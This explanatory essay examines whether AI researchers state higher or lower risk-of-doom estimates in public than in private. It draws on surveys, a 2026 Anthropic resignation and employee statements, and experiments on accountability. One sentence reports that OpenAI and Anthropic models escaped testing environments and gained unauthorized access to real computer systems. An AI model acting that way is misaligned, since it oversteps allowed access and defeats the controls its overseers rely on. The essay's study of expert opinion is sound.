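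### Answers that people agreed to share

People who work on the risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, survey organizers asked people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, but they cover only the 59 people who agreed to share them publicly.

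The difference from the 5% in Grace's survey is unsurprising given who attended. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. The audience that Kestin and Soares polled before the Harvard talk gave an even higher estimate, averaging 50.5%.

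The consent requirement could have changed the summit's figures by affecting who was counted. People with very high estimates might have refused for fear of looking extreme, and people with very low ones to avoid disappointing colleagues. Suppose that 20 more people answered but refused to share their estimates. If those estimates averaged 10%, the mean for all 79 people would be about 28% instead of 34%. If they averaged 60%, it would be about 41%.

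The request for consent to publish may also have changed the answers themselves. Someone who knows, while writing an estimate, that it may be published is in a position more like speaking to a journalist than filling in an anonymous form. Omitting names would help only partly in such a small community. If respondents were asked for consent only after giving their estimates, the request could have affected who was included but not what they had written.

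Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, so the answers could be confidential at best, not anonymous. Interviewees also have to give their opinions directly to someone who may react, unlike respondents to a web survey.

None of these studies randomly varied how much privacy it promised people, so none measures how privacy affects estimates. The summit's median was 20 percentage points above that of Grace's survey, but the two groups also differed in their work, the question they answered and the year they answered it. The surveys also can't show whether a researcher who typed 5% would have told a journalist 2% or 10%. In its 2023 pilot, AI Impacts randomly chose 1,003 addresses to receive an offer of payment and another 1,003 to receive none. It could have tested the effect of privacy by varying the promise of privacy in the same way.

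## What AI researchers say under their own names

Named estimates of p(doom) come from podcasts, interviews, talks and social media posts. Journalists and volunteers copy them into tables, where an offhand remark can appear beside a carefully defined forecast. This evidence is observational. Nobody assigned the speakers to an audience or asked them all the same question, and each decided whether to give a number.

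The numbers cover almost the whole scale. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. As Scribner notes, some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Some of the figures people repeat look very different when read with the original statements.

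| Person | Figure in circulation | What the person was describing |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | >10% | AI killing all humans within a decade of September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50% | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | Doom, if someone builds artificial superintelligence |
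| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | The range outside which Karnofsky considers people overconfident about an AI takeover |
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | <0.01% | A risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | >0% | A risk "big enough to take seriously" |

Christiano put extinction alone at about 20%, less than half the number in the table. Irving's 50% assumes that superintelligence will exist. Someone who shares that view, but gives superintelligence a 60% chance of ever existing and sees no danger from weaker systems, would have an overall estimate of 30%. Altman gave no percentage, and other people turned his phrase into ">0%". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is also listed at ">0%" because he called the risk worth researching carefully. People who avoid giving a number in public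 can therefore still be assigned one, though it is so vague that hardly anyone could disagree with it.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but Shendruk wrote "by 2030" when explaining the estimate to readers. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes a warning that Anthropic believes AI could kill everyone within a decade, but Hubinger had given the decade only as part of a personal estimate. Other figures are old. The 5–50% that circulates for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes from an online question-and-answer session in 2011.

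### The employee statement of July 2026

Company employees often discuss the risk publicly without giving a number. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They saw "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would soon grow too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

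Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both honestly sign this text, so we can't calculate an average p(doom) from the signatures. The comments some signatories added suggest their views varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI is as transformational as electricity, society should be deliberate about how it introduces the technology.

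By July, an Anthropic employee who publicly warned about losing control of AI was saying something the company's chief executive had also signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A view is common knowledge when people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know this too. Common knowledge makes it easier for the next person to speak.

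### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On September 8, 2026, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which draws on a CNN report, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few hours later. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In a seven-post thread on X, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The third post described colleagues who believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and expressed fear in private but softened their wording for the press.

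Hubinger replied 83 minutes after that post, according to the timestamps on the posts Zeteo reproduces. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, gave the estimate of more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. About three hours later, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI responded to Hubinger. Wolfe admitted not knowing the probability of "literal extinction" but thought humanity would need a good deal of luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. The next day Anna Wang of Anthropic, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

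*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the people with the most influence over a company's public message are also the most worried. Marks also wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which is less clear than Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad.

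Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon over the following days. On September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Hubinger gave a percentage, whereas Marks, Wang, Wolfe and Amodei expressed their concern in words.

### Old beliefs, new beliefs or cheaper speech

The replies may have revealed what people had believed all along. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone, and described working out how to prevent this as "literally my day job". But company leaders had already given alarming numbers in public. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Hubinger's figure was lower, but it covered only extinction within ten years, so he may have been more worried than Amodei.

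Some people had probably become more worried. Clark's post described a new doubt. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). In a comment on the July statement, Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. VandeHei and Allen had talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". They do not name their sources, so a drop in the risk of speaking under one's own name cannot easily explain the change.

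The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a view to themselves hear others express it and decide that they can too. Suppose that ten employees all privately put the risk at 20%. One will speak regardless, another once one colleague has spoken, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other nine. All ten end up speaking. If the second employee waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks, even though everyone's estimate is still 20%. The number of people who speak can therefore be a poor measure of how worried a group is.

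Another blogger, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, uses the cascade to explain the thread's wide reach. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his announcement reached 6 million. Paddo attributes the difference to senior colleagues agreeing in public this time. However, Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes much of the reach to the public being more ready to listen after a year of striking AI results and incidents. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, which appeared 18 minutes before the thread. View counts are therefore weak evidence for a cascade.

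The speed of the replies is better evidence, because dozens of people are unlikely to have become convinced within days that AI might kill everyone. Most of them must have held some version of the view already. The summer's events may explain why so many of them were ready to speak in September 2026 and not two years earlier.

A cascade can also lead people to express more worry than they feel. Once hundreds of thousands of users had liked Coxon's post, an employee with a private estimate of 1% had a reason to sound more worried or keep quiet. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but is not sure it is a majority. A researcher who had recently left one of the companies told CNN anonymously that most people in the community would say there is "some chance of it killing everyone", which fits an estimate of 1% as well as one of 50%.

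### Softened for the press or exaggerated for the market

VandeHei and Allen report that critics of the companies repeated the charge that alarming statements are marketing. Both companies were preparing for initial public offerings, and Benthall found it notable that the warnings had returned just then.

Researchers' public estimates are lower than their private ones if, as in Coxon's account, they soften their views for the press, and higher if, as in the marketing account, they exaggerate to impress investors. Hubinger's post doesn't show which account is right, partly because "more than 10%" is a lower bound that someone with a private estimate of 11% or 80% could truthfully give.

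The employees rejected the charge. Coxon wrote in the thread that the warning was not a marketing stunt and told Mills the next day, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, though. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity because it did cost money, while Thomas's offer costs him nothing unless somebody can accept it.

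The companies' behavior also fits poorly with a marketing plan. Anthropic's official statement to CBS stressed its safeguards, according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. A company that wanted to advertise with talk of extinction could have repeated the warning. The Information reported that Hubinger's post might complicate Anthropic's share sale. Particular executives may have exaggerated on other occasions, but marketing is an unlikely explanation for the September replies.

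Lambert offers a third account, in which the employees are sincere but their surroundings distort their judgment. Lambert considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, and describes people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy" that affects their forecasts. If Lambert is right, social pressure has already changed the employees' private estimates, and anonymity would not undo that.

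Asking the same employees anonymously would help test the three accounts. Their estimates should rise if they had been understating the risk in public, fall if they had been exaggerating it for marketing, and stay about the same if Lambert is right. But honest, well-informed people would also give about the same estimate, so an unchanged estimate would not show that Lambert is right about their judgment.

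### Staff who speak without their names

Journalists also report what employees tell them anonymously. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

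Such remarks are confidential at best, since the reporter knows the sources. The employer may not learn who spoke, but the reporter and readers are still an audience, and someone who wants to stop a release has a reason to sound alarmed. We also can't convert these fears into a p(doom), because an employee might oppose releasing a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks while considering extinction very unlikely.

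These employees stayed anonymous even though many of their colleagues had warned about extinction under their own names two months earlier. They may have done so because they were describing unreleased products, which can bring legal and career risks that a general warning does not.

### One person before two audiences

Public statements would be most informative if the same person answered the same question within a few weeks for two audiences, such as podcast listeners and legislators, or investors and colleagues. Both answers would have to cover the same outcome, deadline and conditions.

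Coxon's statements do not meet this standard, although they were only days apart. On X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In an interview with Mills the next day, Coxon reported not having seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The two statements are compatible, because a company can race irresponsibly without yet having cut a particular corner, though the second sounds like the softening for the press that Coxon had described in others. The dates and conditions also differed. In the thread, Coxon mentioned colleagues who feared death by the end of the decade. In a later question-and-answer session, Coxon said that a malevolent AI could appear in the 2030s and that going slower could reduce the risk to 0%.

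Geoffrey Hinton told CNN on August 12, 2026, that the number was between 10% and 20%, and told the BBC on September 9 that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction. Both programs have a general television audience, so comparing these answers reveals little about audience effects. Two older estimates may have been meant for different audiences, but they also cover different time frames. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton introduced an estimate of 10% within 20 years with the words "If I were advising governments". His estimate of more than 50%, given in a question-and-answer session, had no deadline.

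So there is no matched pair of estimates from either Coxon or Hinton. Even a perfect pair would consist of two attributed answers, since podcast listeners and legislators both know who is speaking. It could show that a person adjusts a number to the audience, but researchers would also need the same person's anonymous answer to estimate how far the public numbers are from the private one.

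## Comparing survey answers with public figures

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed people who work on AI risk to find out whether they were more worried than published estimates suggested, an impression he had formed over years of conversations with researchers. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He sent the survey to about 117 people, most of them at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 answered. They estimated the chance that the future's value would end up "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median was 20% for humanity doing too little technical safety research, and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30% and 40%. Bensinger removed the names before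 releasing the answers, so they were confidential rather than anonymous.

Michael Aird, who kept a database of published risk estimates, ranked these results roughly fourth highest of about 15, even though most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organizations. Six readers guessed the results before seeing them, and five put the median estimate of the risk from too little safety research below 20%. People who followed the field closely had apparently underestimated how worried their colleagues were, as we would expect if researchers understate the risk in public. But Bensinger had overestimated how worried researchers were, predicting in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give a similar claim a probability above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so.

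One researcher who joined the discussion of the results reported lowering estimates in conversation but not in a survey. In two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities, the researcher gave unusually low ones for transformative AI arriving within ten years, and noticed only afterwards. The same person felt uneasy about giving an honest answer of 65% in a survey of AI risk in August 2020, expecting respected colleagues to enter 10%, but entered it anyway. The account is first-hand, but it is one person's memory, and the conversations were about when AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

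### Three surveys with lower answers

Aird objected that if people lower their estimates when their names are attached, anonymous surveys should generally produce high ones. Three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100, according to *xrisk questions*, a file of collected estimates. The AI Impacts survey of 2016 also had a median of 5%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett conducted the third survey, the one that had made the researcher uneasy, in August 2020 and published it in 2021. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI.

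The first two surveys are weak counterevidence. The 2008 question covered only extinction by 2100, and AI Impacts mostly asked people outside the safety field. But Carlier and colleagues surveyed much the same community as Bensinger, nine months earlier. Their median of 10% matches the public estimate that the philosopher Toby Ord had given for the next hundred years. Ord's number looks typical of the field compared with their survey, but low compared with Bensinger's.

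Part of the difference between the two surveys comes from who answered. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Carlier and colleagues' survey. The five gave an average estimate of 80% on the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. Without them, the mean on that question falls from 40% to 35%. If we also leave out the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, the mean for the remaining 22 is 28%, not far above the 23% in Carlier and colleagues' survey. But the median for those 22 is still 26%, compared with 10% in Carlier and colleagues' survey.

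The 17 people who left the employer field blank gave an average estimate of 45%, compared with 37% among those who filled it in, or 28% excluding MIRI staff. More pessimistic people may have been more careful not to be identifiable. However, with so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and respondents chose for themselves whether to fill in the field.

Bensinger's own views may also have raised the answers. Respondents knew that Bensinger would read their answers and considered the risk high, and some had been following an online argument in which Bensinger said so. Bensinger acknowledged that this could have caused social desirability bias. Removing the names before publication hid respondents' identities from the public but not from Bensinger, so the survey may have reduced the pressure to give low numbers while adding pressure to give high ones.

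The wording probably contributed too. Clarke thought that a future "drastically" worse than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases were meant to describe nearly the same thing. One of Bensinger's respondents entered 50% for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, but added that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%, a difference of 35 percentage points with no change of audience. Another difference in wording should have had the opposite effect, because Carlier and colleagues counted catastrophes from the deliberate misuse of AI, which Bensinger's question excluded.

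Bensinger let people type any number, while Carlier and colleagues offered a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. A respondent who chose the middle option, perhaps to seem moderate, would have given 20%, so the list does not push everyone towards tiny numbers. But someone with a vague sense that the risk is small has many more answers to choose from than someone with a vague sense that it is large.

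The two surveys differed from each other by about as much as Bensinger's differed from many public estimates, even though each either promised to keep names out of the published results or removed them before release. Neither survey can therefore serve as the true private estimate against which to judge public ones.

### The four parts of a gap

The same problems affect any comparison between a survey and a collection of public statements. Suppose we have one average estimate from interviews with some researchers and another from a survey of other researchers. We can get from the first average to the second by changing one thing at a time.

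| Average | Who answers | Question | Date | Name attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public speakers | Interviewer's | Interview | Yes |
| B | Public speakers | Interviewer's | Interview | No |
| C | Public speakers | Survey's | Interview | No |
| D | Public speakers | Survey's | Survey | No |
| E | Survey respondents | Survey's | Survey | No |

The gap between the public average and the survey average is then

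A − E = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D) + (D − E)

The four terms are the effects of reporting, wording, date and selection. Only the reporting effect, A − B, shows whether people change their number when their name is attached. It equals misreporting only if people answer honestly when anonymous. We observe A and E but none of the averages in between, so we cannot determine the size or sign of any of the four terms from a single gap.

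Carlier and colleagues asked the same people several versions of their question, which gives an idea of how much wording can change the answer. The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe at any time and 5% for one within 50 years. It rose to 25% when respondents were asked to imagine that people in longtermism, effective altruism and similar movements did no further work on AI safety. A journalist who asks about the next 50 years could therefore get half the number that a survey with no deadline would, even if the person answering is equally frank with both.

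The date of an estimate matters more when opinions are changing fast. In *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, McGreevy (2026) reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. The AI Impacts survey, which found a median of 5%, took place in October 2023, almost three years earlier, so the gap between the two figures may partly reflect the passage of time. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could support that policy because of cyberattacks or unemployment, but the 2023 median may well be out of date as a measure of what they now say anonymously.

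### How selection can reverse the sign

An invented population shows how much selection alone can do. Suppose that 900 researchers privately hold 5% and another 100 hold 40%. The true mean is 8.5%. Now suppose that 2% of the less worried researchers speak publicly, which makes 18 people, and that 20% of the more worried ones do, which makes 20. If all 38 state exactly what they believe, the public mean is

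(18 × 5% + 20 × 40%) / 38 ≈ 23%

The public mean is almost three times the true mean, although nobody has misreported anything. The public median is 40%, eight times the true median. Someone who compared these figures with the results of a perfect anonymous survey might conclude that researchers exaggerate in public.

If the 20 worried speakers instead say 20% in public, half their actual estimate, the public mean drops to about 13%. That is still above the true mean of 8.5%, so the comparison still suggests exaggeration even though the only people misreporting are understating the risk. The reporting effect is about −10 percentage points, but the selection effect is about +15. The public mean would fall below the true mean only if the worried speakers cut their estimates from 40% to below 12%.

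Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If 20% of the less worried researchers and 2% of the more worried ones speak, and everyone is honest, the public mean is about 5%. Bensinger thought something like this had happened among people who work on AI risk, and gave reasons that mostly concern who speaks rather than whether they are honest. A scientist who calls a risk likely sounds like a crank, while one who calls it unlikely but worth attention sounds sober. Pessimists may fear starting a panic or encouraging a race to build AI. People with unusual views are also asked to explain them more, and some would rather not spend the time. When only a few people have published estimates, a first estimate that happens to be optimistic may encourage other optimists to publish theirs.

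Whether public estimates overstate or understate a group's concern probably depends on the group. Among AI researchers in general, those who give a public p(doom) have often thought about the subject for years, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found the least concern among experts who knew least about AI safety. Public estimates would then come disproportionately from worried people. Within the safety field, almost everyone knows the arguments, so the fear of looking like a crank may matter more and lower public estimates. The same list of public estimates could therefore be too high to represent AI researchers in general and too low to represent safety researchers.

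### Two anonymous polls, ten times apart

Two surveys that both withheld names produced very different estimates. Before the Harvard talk in March 2026, the audience's median estimate was about ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares collected no identifying information, so the attendees had at least as much privacy as the researchers. Greater fear of exposure among the researchers is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

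Another question in the poll makes it easier to separate selection from wording. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. All three polls used the same wording, so the differences come from the date, the kind of people who answered, or both. Opinions may have changed between 2024 and 2026, but much of the difference between the undergraduates and the attendees is surely because the attendees chose to come to a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

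Knowledge of the subject does not seem to explain the high starting estimates. Attendees who had read a great deal about AI risk gave about the same estimates before the talk as those who had read little, and the groups differed only in how they reacted to it. Among the 15 people with a little prior exposure, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have found the arguments more persuasive, or may have been more willing to go along with the rest of the audience. Even if social pressure caused the entire average rise of six percentage points, the effect would be small compared with the 34-point gap between the audience's mean before the talk and the AI researchers' mean.

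The answer scale makes the comparison less precise. Attendees chose among seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", so people who believed 4% and people who believed one in a million had to give the same answer. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. As a result, the median rose from 50% to 70% after the talk, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in opinion looks about three times as large in the medians as in the means.

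### Percentages and "1 in X"

The answer format can affect an estimate even more than the choice of respondents. The most extreme case is the million-fold drop that the Forecasting Research Institute found in its survey of the public, which compared 912 college graduates with the participants in its 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, between the 0.38% from superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and the 3% from experts.

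The researchers then gave the same group a list of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. The institute's research director suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who give a low percentage often don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. They may mean only that the risk is small, and the number they give depends on the answer format.

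The list of examples may have pulled the answers down. When Karger and colleagues removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest one that remained. The second survey introduced both the examples and the "1 in X" format, so it is unclear how much of the drop each caused. We also cannot say that the lower number is closer to what people believe, because someone who would pick the lowest option on whatever list they are given is ranking AI extinction as the least likely item rather than estimating its probability.

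Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to about one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. The estimate rose more than 14-fold within a minute, although the listener was the same and what each person wanted to hear had not changed.

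People's vague sense of small probabilities also affects the estimates they give under their own names. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and, when pressed for a number, said "Maybe like 15%". That is three times the median estimate from AI researchers in 2023. Khan would appear among the worried in a table of public estimates, although she meant the number to be reassuring.

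Medians of small probabilities are unstable even without a deliberate change of format. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several 2017 studies on Mechanical Turk, an American crowdworking site, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a 100,000-fold difference. The means stayed between 11% and 18% because 11% to 18% of people in each study gave a probability of at least 50%, and these high answers largely determined the average. In such data, the median mostly reflects which number people use to mean "very unlikely", while the mean mostly reflects how many people give very high numbers.

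At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the reference probabilities on experts. Even if they affect AI researchers far less than the public, they could still halve the researchers' estimates, as much as strong social pressure would. Any comparison between an anonymous form and a public statement therefore has to use the same format for both.

### Comparisons that would isolate the reporting effect

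Randomly assigning AI researchers to answer anonymously or by name would remove the other three parts of the gap, as long as both halves received the same question in the same week. Refusals could reintroduce selection, because worried researchers might skip the question if their names would appear. The organizers would have to report how many people in each half declined and check whether refusals could explain the difference.

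Researchers could also invite everyone who has stated a public p(doom) to answer anonymously, using the outcome, deadline and conditions that each person originally specified. They could compare the average anonymous answer with the average public one, so they wouldn't need to link answers to names. If everyone took part, selection couldn't explain a difference between the averages. But some people would have changed their minds since their public statement, so the researchers would also need new public answers. And if people repeated their public number in the anonymous survey out of habit, the comparison would understate the reporting effect.

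As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to give anonymous or named estimates of catastrophe risk, although a small or obscure one may exist. Two recent papers use parts of such a design. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments to detect views on sensitive subjects that direct questions may not reveal, but it tests language models instead of people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave some respondents a year and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a year, but it did not vary who would learn the answer.

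A study comparing anonymous and named answers should be able to find enough respondents. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of the researchers who answered the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 37% would do so under their own names, a study would need about 380 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. AI Impacts received 1,321 answers to that question.

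## Experiments on accountability and known audiences

Psychologists test whether an audience changes people's answers by telling some participants, chosen at random, that they will have to justify their answers to somebody, and assuring the rest that nobody will trace the answers to them. They call the expectation of having to justify an answer accountability. They often also tell participants what the audience thinks. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016.

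### A liberal or a conservative listener

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They told one group that nobody could trace the answers and that researchers at another institution would analyze them. These participants signed with a five-digit number of their own choosing. Everyone else gave their names and expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about the other participant's views, some expected a consistent liberal and some expected a consistent conservative.

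Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating the policies, and the other half did so afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity. A participant who gave only one side of the argument got a 1, and one who was torn between wanting to punish terrible crimes and not wanting to risk executing an innocent person got a 3. Both scales in the table run from 1 to 7, and higher opinion scores indicate more liberal views.

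| Expected listener | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, thoughts afterwards | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, thoughts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, those expecting a liberal listener gave more liberal opinions than the group with no listener, and those expecting a conservative gave more conservative ones. The two groups expecting a listener differed by about a fifth of the scale. People who rated the policies straight away showed no reliable shift. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had thought people might move towards an audience automatically. They concluded that participants had shifted by imagining how the listener saw the issue.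 Those expecting a liberal wrote down fewer conservative thoughts (0.49 per issue, compared with 0.78 in the group with no listener), so the audience had affected their thinking as well as their answers. A researcher who spends an evening preparing for a government hearing might likewise adjust an estimate towards the audience more than one whom a journalist questions without warning.

When participants didn't know the listener's views, their average opinion hardly changed, but they considered more sides of each issue. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because people look for objections before others raise them. Participants with no listener thought less carefully, and the same may be true of people answering anonymous surveys.

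Accountability had the opposite effect once people had rated the policies: those who expected a conversation wrote simpler, more one-sided thoughts than those who did not, apparently to justify the ratings they had just given. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. A researcher who has given an estimate of 10% on a podcast may similarly look for reasons to defend it if challenged. The public estimate would then change more slowly than new evidence warrants.

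### When accountability improves judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces errors in judgment, has no effect, or increases them. It helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock also stressed that people should respect the audience. A journalist who asks a well-known researcher for a p(doom) rarely meets all these conditions, because the researcher usually has a position already and can guess which answer would make a headline.

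A chapter from the National Academies cites experiments in which accountability improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20% on many occasions, about a fifth of those events occur. But the chapter also cites experiments in which accountable people stuck with failing investments or paid more attention to nearly irrelevant details. Tetlock and colleagues report that accountability reduced overconfidence, while telling people that a task was important made it worse.

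### Saying is believing

Tetlock described to Beck what psychologists call elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own when the audience leaves. In such cases, people would give their original opinion if they answered anonymously. Other experiments suggest that people don't always return to their original view.

*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) recounts a 1978 experiment in which Higgins and Rholes asked participants to read about a man whose behavior could be interpreted kindly or unkindly. Participants then described the man, without naming him, so that somebody who knew him could guess who he was. They wrote kinder descriptions if they thought this person liked him. When they tried to recall the original text, even two weeks later, their memories were slanted in the same direction as their descriptions,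 which is called the "saying is believing" effect. The effect disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the audience's opinion was not enough to change their memories.

Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on trusting the audience. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne described a man called Michael to a listener called Armin. Coders rated the students' later recollections from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). When the experimenters said that Armin had recognized Michael, recollections averaged 0.84 among students who thought Armin liked Michael and −0.63 among those who thought Armin disliked him. When they said that Armin had guessed wrong, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, too close to count as a difference. Students in both feedback groups had slanted their descriptions before receiving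 this feedback, so the descriptions cannot explain why only those told that Armin had succeeded misremembered.

In a second experiment, 66 students wrote descriptions for either a fellow student or a trainee hairdresser. They slanted their descriptions for both audiences, but their memories clearly shifted the same way only after they wrote for a fellow student. The more participants trusted their reader's judgment of other people, the more biased their memories were. Pinelli (2022) had people address more than one audience and found that their memories shifted only towards an audience that had supposedly recognized the person described.

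If the same holds for p(doom), a researcher who gives a low number to a manager they don't trust would privately keep their own estimate, while one who gives a high number at a workshop with colleagues they respect might come to believe it.

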